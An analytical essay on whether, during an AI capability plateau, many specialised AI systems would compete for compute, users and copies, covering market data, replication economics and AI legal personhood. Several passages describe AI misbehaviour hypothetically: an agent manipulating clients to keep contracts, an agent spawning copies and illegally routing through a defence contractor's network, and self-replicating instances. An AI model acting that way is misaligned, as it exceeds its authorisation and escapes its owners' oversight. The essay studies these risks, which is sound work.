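# Would many specialised AI systems compete for influence if AI progress levelled off?

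## What does the scenario assume?

The scenario assumes that AI capabilities stop rising quickly and that the economy takes years to absorb what already exists. Many AI systems, each made for a particular job, compete for computing power, for users and for the chance to be copied into the next round of products. In the older and better-known scenario, a single system improves so fast that it overtakes every rival and every government. The scenario with many systems draws partly on the engineer Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services. It raises a separate concern that competition might reward traits nobody chose, possibly including a tendency to gather power.

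The scenario rests on assumptions about speed and on assumptions about competition. They can fail separately.

### Slow takeoff, then a plateau

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms the world. According to the research group AI Impacts, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff in 2018, which is that world output must complete a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows at roughly 3% and takes over twenty years to double.

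In *arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of human-level AI would still have almost as large an impact. The impact should therefore arrive early and gradually. Christiano thought this kind of argument had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The test has a weakness because it measures output rather than AI. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI-driven part starts small and grows faster than the rest, but barely affects the totals until late. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and triples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. In the first year AI adds two percentage points to growth, which could be mistaken for normal variation. In the fourth it adds about forty. A later report by Tom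 Davidson for Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by measuring the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

The question of competing systems needs only a looser sense of slow takeoff, in which advanced AI spreads through the economy over years and no company's model suddenly jumps ahead or leaves all the others behind. For example, accountants might adopt advanced AI first, then clinics, then builders' merchants.

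The scenario also assumes a plateau, a long period in which the best AI systems gain little in capability, though prices, products and adoption may keep changing. Similarly, passenger jets cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s, but fares, routes and passenger numbers have changed enormously. A plateau is slightly at odds with the other assumption, Christiano's slow takeoff, which ends in explosive growth. If the plateau began early enough, the world economy might never double in four years.

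A purpose-built system is one trained, tuned or configured for one kind of job, such as answering complaints for a broadband company. Often the vendor has added instructions, data and an interface to a general model sold for many kinds of work. An agent uses tools to take a series of actions towards a task, with little step-by-step direction. For example, a chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon lists some, while an agent compares the fares, checks the calendar, pays and files the receipt. Influence is control over resources and decisions, including money, computing power, users and the design of later systems. A navigation app that most drivers in a town follow has influence over which streets fill up at five o'clock, although the app does not seek influence. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep influence.

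### Many systems, selection and power-seeking

People discussing this scenario often conflate three claims, none of which implies the next: that many AI systems exist, that some get kept and copied more than others, and that some act to gain influence.

Suppose forty tax-filing systems are on sale in one country. Every spring, accountants compare error rates and fees, renew their contracts for the best systems and drop the others. The surviving vendors reuse their prompts and training data in the next year's version, and newcomers license or imitate them. After six seasons, nearly every return in the country goes through descendants of four of the original forty. This is selection on any reasonable meaning of the word, because the systems varied, buyers kept some and dropped others, and the differences passed to later versions. The trait that spread was accuracy on depreciation schedules.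 Each system still just turns payslips and receipts into a completed form, and none has done anything to win or keep a customer.

The four surviving lines now have influence, because an error common to all of them would alter millions of returns, though none of them sought it. The case is less clear if a vendor makes its clients' records hard to export, so that leaving becomes a nuisance. The company is then seeking power and using the software to get it. The system itself would be seeking power only if it took such steps itself. For example, an agent with access to clients' email might talk them out of switching because earlier versions that did so kept more contracts. Some researchers argue that selection tends to produce this kind of behaviour. They may be right, but they have to show how the copying leads to the behaviour, and calling the process "selection" doesn't explain that.

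Some of the claims could also be true without the others. If forty town councils each commission a system for scheduling bin collections and keep it for twenty years, there are many systems but almost no selection among them. A system without rivals could still seek power, as people feared in the older picture.

### What could cause a plateau

At least four things could flatten the curve, and they would leave quite different markets behind them.

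Training methods might stop yielding gains. Current models go through two main stages: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, and reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good results teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. One stage can stall while the other keeps producing gains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, looked at figures that OpenAI published for its own models and saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a sharper example: GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (the error in a model's predictions of unseen text) but capability scores of 127 and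 149. A full technical plateau would need every stage to stop yielding gains at about the same time. That would presumably affect all the leading companies, and the laggards would catch up. Prices could keep falling, and firms could keep deploying the same models in more offices, in as many copies as they had chips to run.

A plateau caused by cost is different, because a better system exists but most buyers can't justify using it. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task when it took first place on a widely used benchmark index in November 2026. O'Shei advises people building agents to send work to such a model only when cheaper and faster ones fail. But this kind of limit can ease, because vendors can change price, speed and capability separately. The same release was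 cheaper than its predecessor and up to 30% faster, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. A plateau caused by cost alone would also affect only ordinary buyers, since a bank or an army could pay for the better system.

A shortage of chips or electricity would limit both the training of bigger models and the number of copies of existing ones that could run, so systems would compete for computing power. Better algorithms would still be possible, and would be more valuable than before. No such shortage has stopped growth so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There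 are some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. They also estimate that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, so a shortage would start from a very uneven distribution.

The last possible cause is a legal or agreed cap, whose effect would depend on what it measures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a series of common limits, defined partly by pretraining loss. Each AI company would promise to stop at a limit until it met a standard, fixed beforehand, for understanding and monitoring its models. Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic was concerned that companies under such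 a cap would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 gives an idea of how much models could still improve under such a cap. A cap on loss alone would therefore be a poor way to produce a plateau. It also wouldn't limit prices, integration into other products or the number of copies.

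For competition between systems, the most important difference between the possible causes of a levelling-off is probably how many copies of a system they allow. Under technical limits or most conceivable caps, copying would still be cheap, so a successful variant could spread as fast as customers wanted it. Under a chip shortage, each additional copy of one system would leave less computing capacity for others.

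### No plateau by late 2026

AI progress had not levelled off by December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues note that the new score is above the trend for models that reason at length before answering, which was already steeper than the earlier trend, but they caution that it is one data point. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted competing curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

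*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The figures give each model's log-perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gives to the right continuation rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

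There are reasons to doubt the slope. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI concedes the test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes the slope to OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, which let it benefit from two years of accumulated research at once. That seems plausible, and it is a good reason not to extend the line far into 2027. But it isn't evidence of a plateau, since a company that is catching up is still making progress.

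Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. Models may still be improving quickly towards that standard, though. A plateau could also be hard to spot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, so scores may level off only because a test has too few hard questions.

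The slow-takeoff assumption has weakened too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a drastic speed-up began around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, but others read the evidence similarly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responds to a METR report on how much AI already accelerates AI research. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation of that research soon, and moderately towards expecting runaway progress once it happens.

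### Where a plateau could still matter

AI progress could level off by choice. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe a public campaign, Team Human, for an international agreement to slow AI down. Current policy is far weaker. Six American companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but its commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. Even the executives who want a slowdown don't propose stopping progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with speed limits, meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. An agreed slowdown on this model would bring slower progress rather than a plateau. It would still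 lengthen the period in which systems of similar ability compete for customers, and it wouldn't stop that competition.

A plateau can also arise without any agreement, and to some extent one already has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges the record-holding model not appreciably better for most everyday purposes than Claude Opus 5.5, a lesser model from the same company. A more capable system can't make a correct tax return more correct. In markets for tasks like this, buyers experience a plateau whatever happens at the frontier, and vendors have to compete on price, convenience, trust or how hard it is to leave. These vendors are less protected than they would be in a general plateau, because frontier models keep improving and a cheap general model can enter the market at any time.

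## Would a plateau leave many specialised systems or a few general ones?

A plateau would probably leave many specialised products competing for buyers, most of them running on a few general models. How many products survived would depend on how long each could stay better or cheaper than a general model used directly, and a plateau should make that period longer.

The rest of this analysis depends on how many AI systems there are. A handful of systems in an oligopoly can watch and respond to one another. If there are thousands and none matters much individually, the methods that economists and biologists use for large populations fit better.

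### What each kind of system has in its favour

A specialist's best asset is often data that nobody else has. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for large AI models, gives the example of a manufacturer with its own records of production plans, machinery, product quality and supplies. A general model can't learn these from the web, but the manufacturer can use them to tune one for far less than it would cost to train a model from scratch.

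A small model tuned for one job can also be cheaper to run. Integration protects specialists too, because a system that settles insurance claims has to work with the insurer's old ledger and its rules about who may approve what, and connecting it to these can take longer than choosing the model. Regulation can also favour specialists, because an inspector can check a system that reads mammograms against a few thousand mammograms, but there's no comparable test for a general-purpose system.

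A general model can spread the cost of its training over many uses. Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into a very large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for each answer. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Spread over a thousand uses, that comes to $130,000 each. A general system is also useful because a single job often involves several kinds of task. A tenant's email about a broken boiler may involve a photograph, a lease, a plumber's diary and a payment, and one general system can deal with all of them without passing the case between specialised systems. The landlord also has only one supplier to vet and one bill to pay.

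A specialised system built on a general model also benefits from the low cost of pretraining, so in practice few vendors need to choose between specialising and using a general model. Their main competitors are customers who rent the same general model and write their own instructions.

### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a specialist system for insurance claims costs $3 million to build and earns $250,000 a month, after running costs, for as long as it beats the general model. The vendor breaks even if that lead lasts 12 months, loses $1.5 million if it lasts 6, and makes a profit of $6 million if it lasts 36.

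When models are improving quickly, the most popular ones are soon replaced. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. They found that the leading model typically held first place for only a few months. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed that February.

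Cheap specialised systems can still be profitable despite this. If a vendor spends $150,000 on instructions and light tuning, and earns the same $250,000 a month, it recovers the money in under three weeks. A vendor whose advantage lies in private data can also move the data to a newer base model and keep much of its lead. So rapid progress favours lightly customised products, and a plateau would make the $3 million system a better investment, because the general model would stop getting better at the job.

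The general model's price could still fall, though, which would change the result. Suppose an insurer handles 500,000 claims a month. The general model costs it 40 cents a claim, plus 20 cents for mistakes that the specialist would avoid. The insurer will pay up to 60 cents a claim for the specialist, which costs 10 cents to run. That leaves a margin of up to 50 cents a claim, or $250,000 a month. Now suppose the general model's price and the specialist's running cost fall together, while the specialist's greater accuracy is still worth 20 cents a claim.

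A second specialist makes as many mistakes as the general model, and its only advantage is that it costs 10 cents to run instead of 60. It starts with the same monthly earnings, but has nothing else to charge for once the general model becomes cheap.

| General model's price and specialist's running cost | More accurate specialist: break-even, and profit from a 36-month lead | Specialist that is only cheaper to run: break-even, and profit from a 36-month lead |
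|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 months, $6.0 million | 12 months, $6.0 million |
| Halve every year | 15 months, $2.9 million | 20 months, $0.8 million |
| Fall 1,000-fold in two years | 25 months, $1.1 million | Never, loss of $2.1 million |

The last row is based on real prices. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of a GPT-4-level model fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Prices might not fall so fast in a plateau, especially one caused by a chip shortage, but the example suggests that a specialised system's price advantage may not last.

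Even the more accurate specialist would do less well than in this example. The vendor there keeps everything the insurer saves, but a three-year lead over the general model would attract rival specialists, who would push the price down. The insurer could also run a very cheap general model five times on each claim and compare the answers, which would close some of the accuracy gap. The safest leads probably rest on things a buyer can't get by spending more on computing power, like private records or a regulator's approval.

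### Bounded services or general agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the best-known argument for a world of specialised systems. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a part. The collection could eventually cover everything people want done, including developing new services. It would then be as general as any single superintelligent agent, even though nobody had built such an agent.

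The economic part of the argument is that customers pay for results, such as a car ride or a mathematical proof, and no single service needs every skill. Drexler therefore saw little practical reason to build a self-modifying agent with broad goals of its own, which would be harder to make and riskier to use. Separate components are easier to test and replace, and independent systems can check one another's work.

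Drexler didn't claim that such a world would be safe or stable. He conceded in the report that there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and that somebody will probably build the agents unless actively prevented, partly because so many people want to. He also left open whether services interacting with each other could produce agent-like behaviour.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* contains what many people regard as the natural reply, although it was responding to an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern answers that people want to be at their destination without having to drive, not to be given excellent directions.

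Gwern argues that as software improves, the delay caused by human supervision creates a stronger economic incentive to remove the supervisor. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, improving the software can't make the whole process more than twice as fast. Gwern also argues that, with enough experience, an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose only to give advice. It can often do better because it can decide which data to collect and what to compute next.

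The size of the incentive is uncertain but could be very large. In a growth model from RAND, an American research organisation, an economy that uses AI agents grows on average 3.8 percentage points faster per year between 2025 and 2045 than one that keeps AI as a tool under human direction. The model assumes that people solve the safety problems.

None of this settles whether the winners would be general. A trading program that buys and sells without asking anyone is an agent, but it is highly specialised. Gwern's argument gives vendors of specialised systems a strong reason to let them act, and Drexler's framework already allows for agents as one kind of service. The case for general agents also requires that customers want whole errands done and that those errands involve more than one service. That seems right for the landlord with the broken boiler, but much less so for a laboratory that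 wants 40,000 blood samples classified the same way every night.

A general agent could also take the customer's request and pass parts of it to the specialists. Drexler allows for this too, as a service that coordinates the others behind a single interface. The specialists would survive, but they would compete to be chosen by the coordinating agent, and whoever ran that agent would have a great deal of influence over which of them got work.

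### What the model market looks like

In the data from OpenRouter, the number of models rose from 253 to 651 between January and December 2025, and the number of companies and groups creating them rose from 43 to 85. Nearly all the new creators released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number of companies with closed models, which are available only through the creator or its partners, stayed at ten from April to December.

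No model led in every kind of work. Programmers used some of the most capable models, while people translating text mostly used much weaker and cheaper ones. Even the more demanding tenth of usage included models well below the best available. But the models at the low end were largely cheap general ones, so this is better evidence that buyers' needs vary than that models are specialising.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a quick and inexpensive model for programming released in August 2025, is the nearest thing to a successful specialist in the data. It took the lead in programming from Anthropic's models. Demirer and colleagues didn't compare tuned specialists with general models on the same jobs, and their count leaves out products that merely add instructions and an interface to somebody else's model. If an accountancy program runs on Claude, its traffic appears as traffic for Claude. The data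 therefore can't show how many specialised products there are or how well they perform.

Within each kind of work, usage was concentrated. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of competitors' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Programming, health and marketing had values between 3,000 and 5,000, about the same as two or three equal firms. Translation was close to 8,000, about what the index would be if one model did 89% of the work and another did 11%. The index for all the work combined was much lower, because different models led in different kinds of work.

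A market can be both crowded and concentrated. If each of a thousand jobs had two or three serious competing systems, there might be a few thousand systems in total. But a given buyer would choose among very few of them, and a system for drafting leases wouldn't compete with one for reading X-rays, except perhaps for chips.

Customers could switch models easily on OpenRouter, but they often switched only to the next version from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, and usage of the other leading models barely changed. Fradkin's earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that adoption of a new model rises fast and then levels off within weeks.

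Larger firms seemed to rely mostly on one model. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret the use of additional models as experimentation. If they're right, few firms were choosing a different model for each job, as a market of specialists would need them to. But Azure offered a limited range of models at the time, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and start-ups, so neither dataset represents the whole economy.

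Price alone didn't determine which models people used either. Open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, but their share of OpenRouter usage rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Buyers evidently valued something the benchmarks didn't measure, which for consumers may partly be style. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used people's choices between pairs of answers and found that their tastes differ mainly over style, including tone, length and formatting. Such differences could keep several general models in business long after they become equally capable.

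### How quickly followers would catch up

A plateau would threaten the leading general models as well, because open-weight models are close behind them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

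If the leaders stopped improving and the followers kept their pace, models roughly as good as the leaders' would be free to download within about half a year. The followers might stall too, since a chip shortage would also affect them and some of them improve partly by training on the leaders' output. But the leaders have to renew their lead every few months, which would be hard to do with nothing new to release.

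This would make the main component of specialised systems cheap for both vendors and their customers. It could still favour specialists. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation work, and that this success will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields.

### Would the market consolidate?

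Industries often start with many producers and keep only a few as they mature. The economist Steven Klepper studied this process, called a shakeout, in American manufacturing. The United States had more than 200 carmakers around 1909 and only about ten by the early 1940s, although the number of cars had grown enormously. Klepper argued that a large firm can spread the cost of a better production method over more units, so it invests more in such methods and its costs fall further. Prices then drop, and small or late entrants leave the industry.

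AI models have the same kind of fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra describe a similar history for digital platforms, where companies competed fiercely at a loss for years until one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits. They think some of the forces behind this are weaker for AI, since one person gains little directly from other people using the same chatbot. Customers' reluctance to switch works in much the same way for both.

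Two of the pressures they identify depend on continued progress. The cost of training a leading model keeps rising, which reduces the number of companies that a market of a given size can support. And a company with better AI can use it to develop the next model faster, so its lead may grow. A plateau would weaken both pressures. Investors might also stop funding companies that lose money in the hope of pulling ahead, and some of these would then merge or close. The outcome is very uncertain, but the most likely result seems to be a few large suppliers of general models, under pressure from free ones.

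Specialists might avoid a shakeout for longer. The American laser industry went about three decades without one, which Klepper and Ajay Bhaskarabhatla linked to its division into submarkets, where success with one type of laser gave a firm little advantage in another. The shakeout came after a newer type proved useful across several submarkets. A general AI model is already useful across nearly all AI submarkets, so the comparison is only partly reassuring for specialists. They would need their data, integration and approvals to keep the submarkets separate.

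### Many products on a few models

Counting products can make the AI market look far more varied than it is. Korinek and Vipra report that after OpenAI introduced custom versions of ChatGPT in November 2023, customers and developers created more than 100,000 of them, all of which depended on OpenAI's models.

If the forty tax-filing systems from earlier have equal shares of the market, the concentration index is 250, which is extremely low. But if twenty of them run on one general model, twelve on another and eight on a third, the index measured by underlying model is 3,800. A buyer who switches to another tax system at random then has about a 36% chance of staying on the same model.

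The OpenRouter data help less on this point than they first appear to. Demirer and colleagues found that concentration within each kind of work was about the same whether they counted models or their creators. They concluded that the models in use often came from the same creator, but the similarity suggests the opposite. If one company had two models with half the work each, the concentration index would be 5,000 by model and 10,000 by creator. Similar values imply that each creator mostly had one popular model per kind of work. The dependence is among the products built on the models, which the marketplace doesn't count.

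Forty products built on three models can still differ in their instructions, data, tools and customers, and buyers can keep some and drop others because of those differences. But products built on the same model share its abilities and many of its faults, so they may fail together, and they may also find it easier to coordinate. Drexler hopes that independent systems would check each other's work, but that check is weaker if both are the same model with different instructions.

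The supplier of a base model also has power over all the vendors that build on it. It can raise its price, launch a competing product or give some customers a head start, as OpenAI did when it offered Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4. Vendors that use an open-weight model are better protected, because they can keep their copy and run it on anyone's chips.

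## What would the systems compete for, and who would own what they won?

AI systems would compete for computing power, users, money, data, permissions and a place in the design of the next version. Winning any of these can lead to more copies of a system, though by different routes and at very different speeds. In nearly every case, a person or company owns the winnings and decides whether to use them to make more copies.

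### Routes to more copies

Computing power is the most direct route to influence. Every running copy occupies chips, so a vendor that gets more chips can start more copies the same day. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power. It also notes that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem in September 2026. OpenAI didn't have to find customers for those agents first, because it had the chips and chose to use them that way.

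Money pays for chips, engineers, advertising and price cuts. Users bring in money and create a need for more copies of a system, because a help desk with twice as many callers has to hold about twice as many conversations at once. Some users stay because they have become attached to a system, which protects the copies already running.

Data builds influence more slowly. A system that settles insurance claims produces a record of which decisions customers appealed, and its vendor can use that record to make the next version more accurate and increase sales. If the insurer keeps the record under the contract, whichever vendor it hires next gets the advantage.

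Permissions include the right to read patient records, make payments or start other agents. A regulator's approval can allow every hospital in a country to use a product. An agent with permission to start other agents can make copies of itself until it reaches its spending limit, without anyone approving each copy.

Finally, developers reuse old prompts, start training from old weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and train new models on the answers of existing ones. More chips and customers mean more running copies of the current version, which its maker may retire within months, but reuse carries its traits into later versions. Even a model with few users could spread its traits widely if its answers helped to train a popular successor.

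*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, lists a similar set of scarce resources that agents might bid for, including specialised tools and priority in the queue for tasks.

### What counts as a competitor

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents. The household ends up illegally connected through a defence contractor's network, and by the time the FBI calls, the small agents no longer exist. The number of AI systems involved depends on whether one counts models, running copies or groups of copies with a common goal.

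The same difficulty arises when a broadband company replaces its customer-service agent with a cheaper one. Suppose the company receives 200,000 complaints a month. The old vendor charges 90 cents a complaint and pays 30 cents of that to the supplier of the general model it uses. A rival charges 60 cents. Its agent runs on the same general model, but sends it longer instructions, which costs 35 cents a complaint. Ignoring other costs, the switch has these results:

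| Level | In this example | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The general model | Do more work; the supplier earns $10,000 a month more |
| Prompt | The old vendor's instructions for handling complaints | Disappears here, but survives at the vendor's other customers |
| Configured agent | The model with those instructions and access to this company's accounts | Shuts down |
| Product | The old vendor's complaints service | Loses one customer |
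| Lineage | Successive versions of that service | Continues if the vendor reuses its prompts and data |
| Firm | The old vendor | Loses $120,000 a month |

The rival vendor gains $50,000 a month and the broadband company saves $60,000, but the company's callers may be no better off. Even if the company is pleased with the new agent, 6,000 callers a month are worse off if it gets an extra 3% of complaints wrong.

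The maker can also keep the customer when its system loses to another system it made. If the cheaper agent had been the old vendor's own new version, the old agent would still have shut down, but the vendor would have kept the contract. Anthropic kept its users in much the same way when Claude 3.7 Sonnet displaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes selection at the level of single instances. Customers rehire an instance that has done a job for them, and platforms remove instances that break their rules, so each stays or goes because of its own actions. The broadband company, by contrast, drops all the old vendor's instances together, including any that handled every complaint perfectly, because of a price that none of them set. A prediction about which traits will spread therefore has to specify the level at which copying happens. Fierce competition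 between vendors could transform their prompts without changing the underlying weights.

### When success pays for copies

Suppose one copy of a system costs $1 to run for a period and earns $1.20, and its owner withdraws 10% of the revenue. A hundred copies earn $120, the owner takes $12, and the remaining $108 pays for 108 copies in the next period. In general:

growth factor = revenue per copy × share reinvested ÷ cost of a copy

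Here that is 1.20 × 0.9 ÷ 1 = 1.08, so the number of copies grows 8% a period. If the owner withdraws the entire profit of $20, or one sixth of the revenue, the remaining $100 pays for the same hundred copies and growth stops. Withdrawing more than that reduces the number of copies.

These differences compound. After twenty periods, a hundred copies become about 466 if the owner withdraws 10% each period, and about 3,834 if the owner withdraws nothing. A less profitable system can also outgrow a more profitable one. A rival that earns only $1.12 per copy, but whose owner reinvests everything, would have about 965 copies by then, roughly twice as many as the system that earns $1.20 and whose owner withdraws 10%.

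Revenue per copy would soon fall, because the number of broadband complaints is limited. With a 10% withdrawal, growth stops once revenue falls to about $1.11 per copy, and with no withdrawal it continues until revenue reaches $1. A chip shortage would also limit growth, by raising the cost of each copy. At $1.20 of revenue and a 10% withdrawal, an 8% rise in that cost is enough to stop growth.

Owners can also add money. If each copy of a system costs a dollar and earns 90 cents, the system loses money, but if investors contribute another 20 cents per copy, the number of copies grows 10% a period. Investors can keep doing this for as long as they expect a return, though a plateau may make a return harder to promise. An owner can also spend a successful system's profits on its replacement. The firm would then grow while the system that earned the money disappeared.

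Lo and Zhao define a similar quantity, yield, as the number of new instances that one instance's revenue and other resources can finance in a normal cycle. In their model, a "self-directed" instance devotes all its resources to its own replication. At present, an owner decides how to use an instance's resources, and therefore whether its success leads to replication. A very profitable system may leave few copies because its owner prefers dividends.

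### Agent markets and the human economy

To reinvest, an agent must also be able to buy chips with its earnings. Tomašev and colleagues call an agent market permeable to the extent that it and the human economy can affect each other. A test marketplace where agents trade tokens with one another is nearly impermeable, while an agent that books hotel rooms with its user's money is trading in the ordinary economy. They also distinguish designed markets from those that emerge as people adopt agents.

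On the present course, they expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone having planned it. A fully permeable one would just be AI agents taking part in the existing economy. How permeable it becomes depends on many separate choices about where agents may trade, so no single company or government controls it. Complete separation would make the agents useless, since they have to deal with people and ordinary businesses at some point. The paper's main concern about high permeability is contagion, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices.

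This is a forecast, and the paper doesn't measure how much agents already trade, but at least one later experiment fits it well. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Nothing separates the shop from the human economy, and its owner could spend the profits on more agents. If agents earned only tokens that nobody would exchange for dollars or computing power, their earnings couldn't be used to pay for copies. Tomašev and colleagues suggest special currencies for agents mainly to contain crises, but strict limits on exchange could also slow reinvestment.

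### Whether an AI system can own property or run a company

AI systems are not legal persons under American law, so they can't own property or make contracts in their own right. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood by statute. The bans change little for now, but they stop judges in those states from recognising AI systems as persons later. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the vast majority of legal systems recognise only humans and juridical persons, such as companies, although a state could choose to add AI systems.

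An agent can still make a contract for somebody else. The Innovation Attorney explains that, under Delaware law, the contract binds the person or company the agent acts for only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. If a broadband company authorises its customer-service agent to offer refunds of up to $50, and the agent promises a customer $40, the company owes the customer $40.

The law is less clear about whether an AI system can run a company. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues point out. John Nay, founder of Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that several states have no law clearly forbidding an AI agent from running a company. He and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, repeat that claim in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). Government Technology reports that Patibanda-Sanchez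 told a state commission that an agent could be used to raise money or buy companies but probably couldn't start a limited liability company. The four state bans don't settle whether an AI system can run a company either. A Missouri Senate bill, *SB 1474*, would go further and void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager.

Delaware is considering the opposite approach. A draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" managed by an AI agent, at first only in a supervised trial. The company could own property and sue in its own name. It would have exactly one member, a human being or an ordinary Delaware entity, with a right to its profits. The member would have to keep a minimum amount of capital in the company, and would lose limited liability by leaving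 it undercapitalised, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. An AI company couldn't be the member, so it couldn't directly own another AI company. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature.

A capital requirement might slow replication through new companies, since each company would need its own reserve. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank doubts that such requirements work, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create and an owner can split one business among many of them, each with very little capital (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

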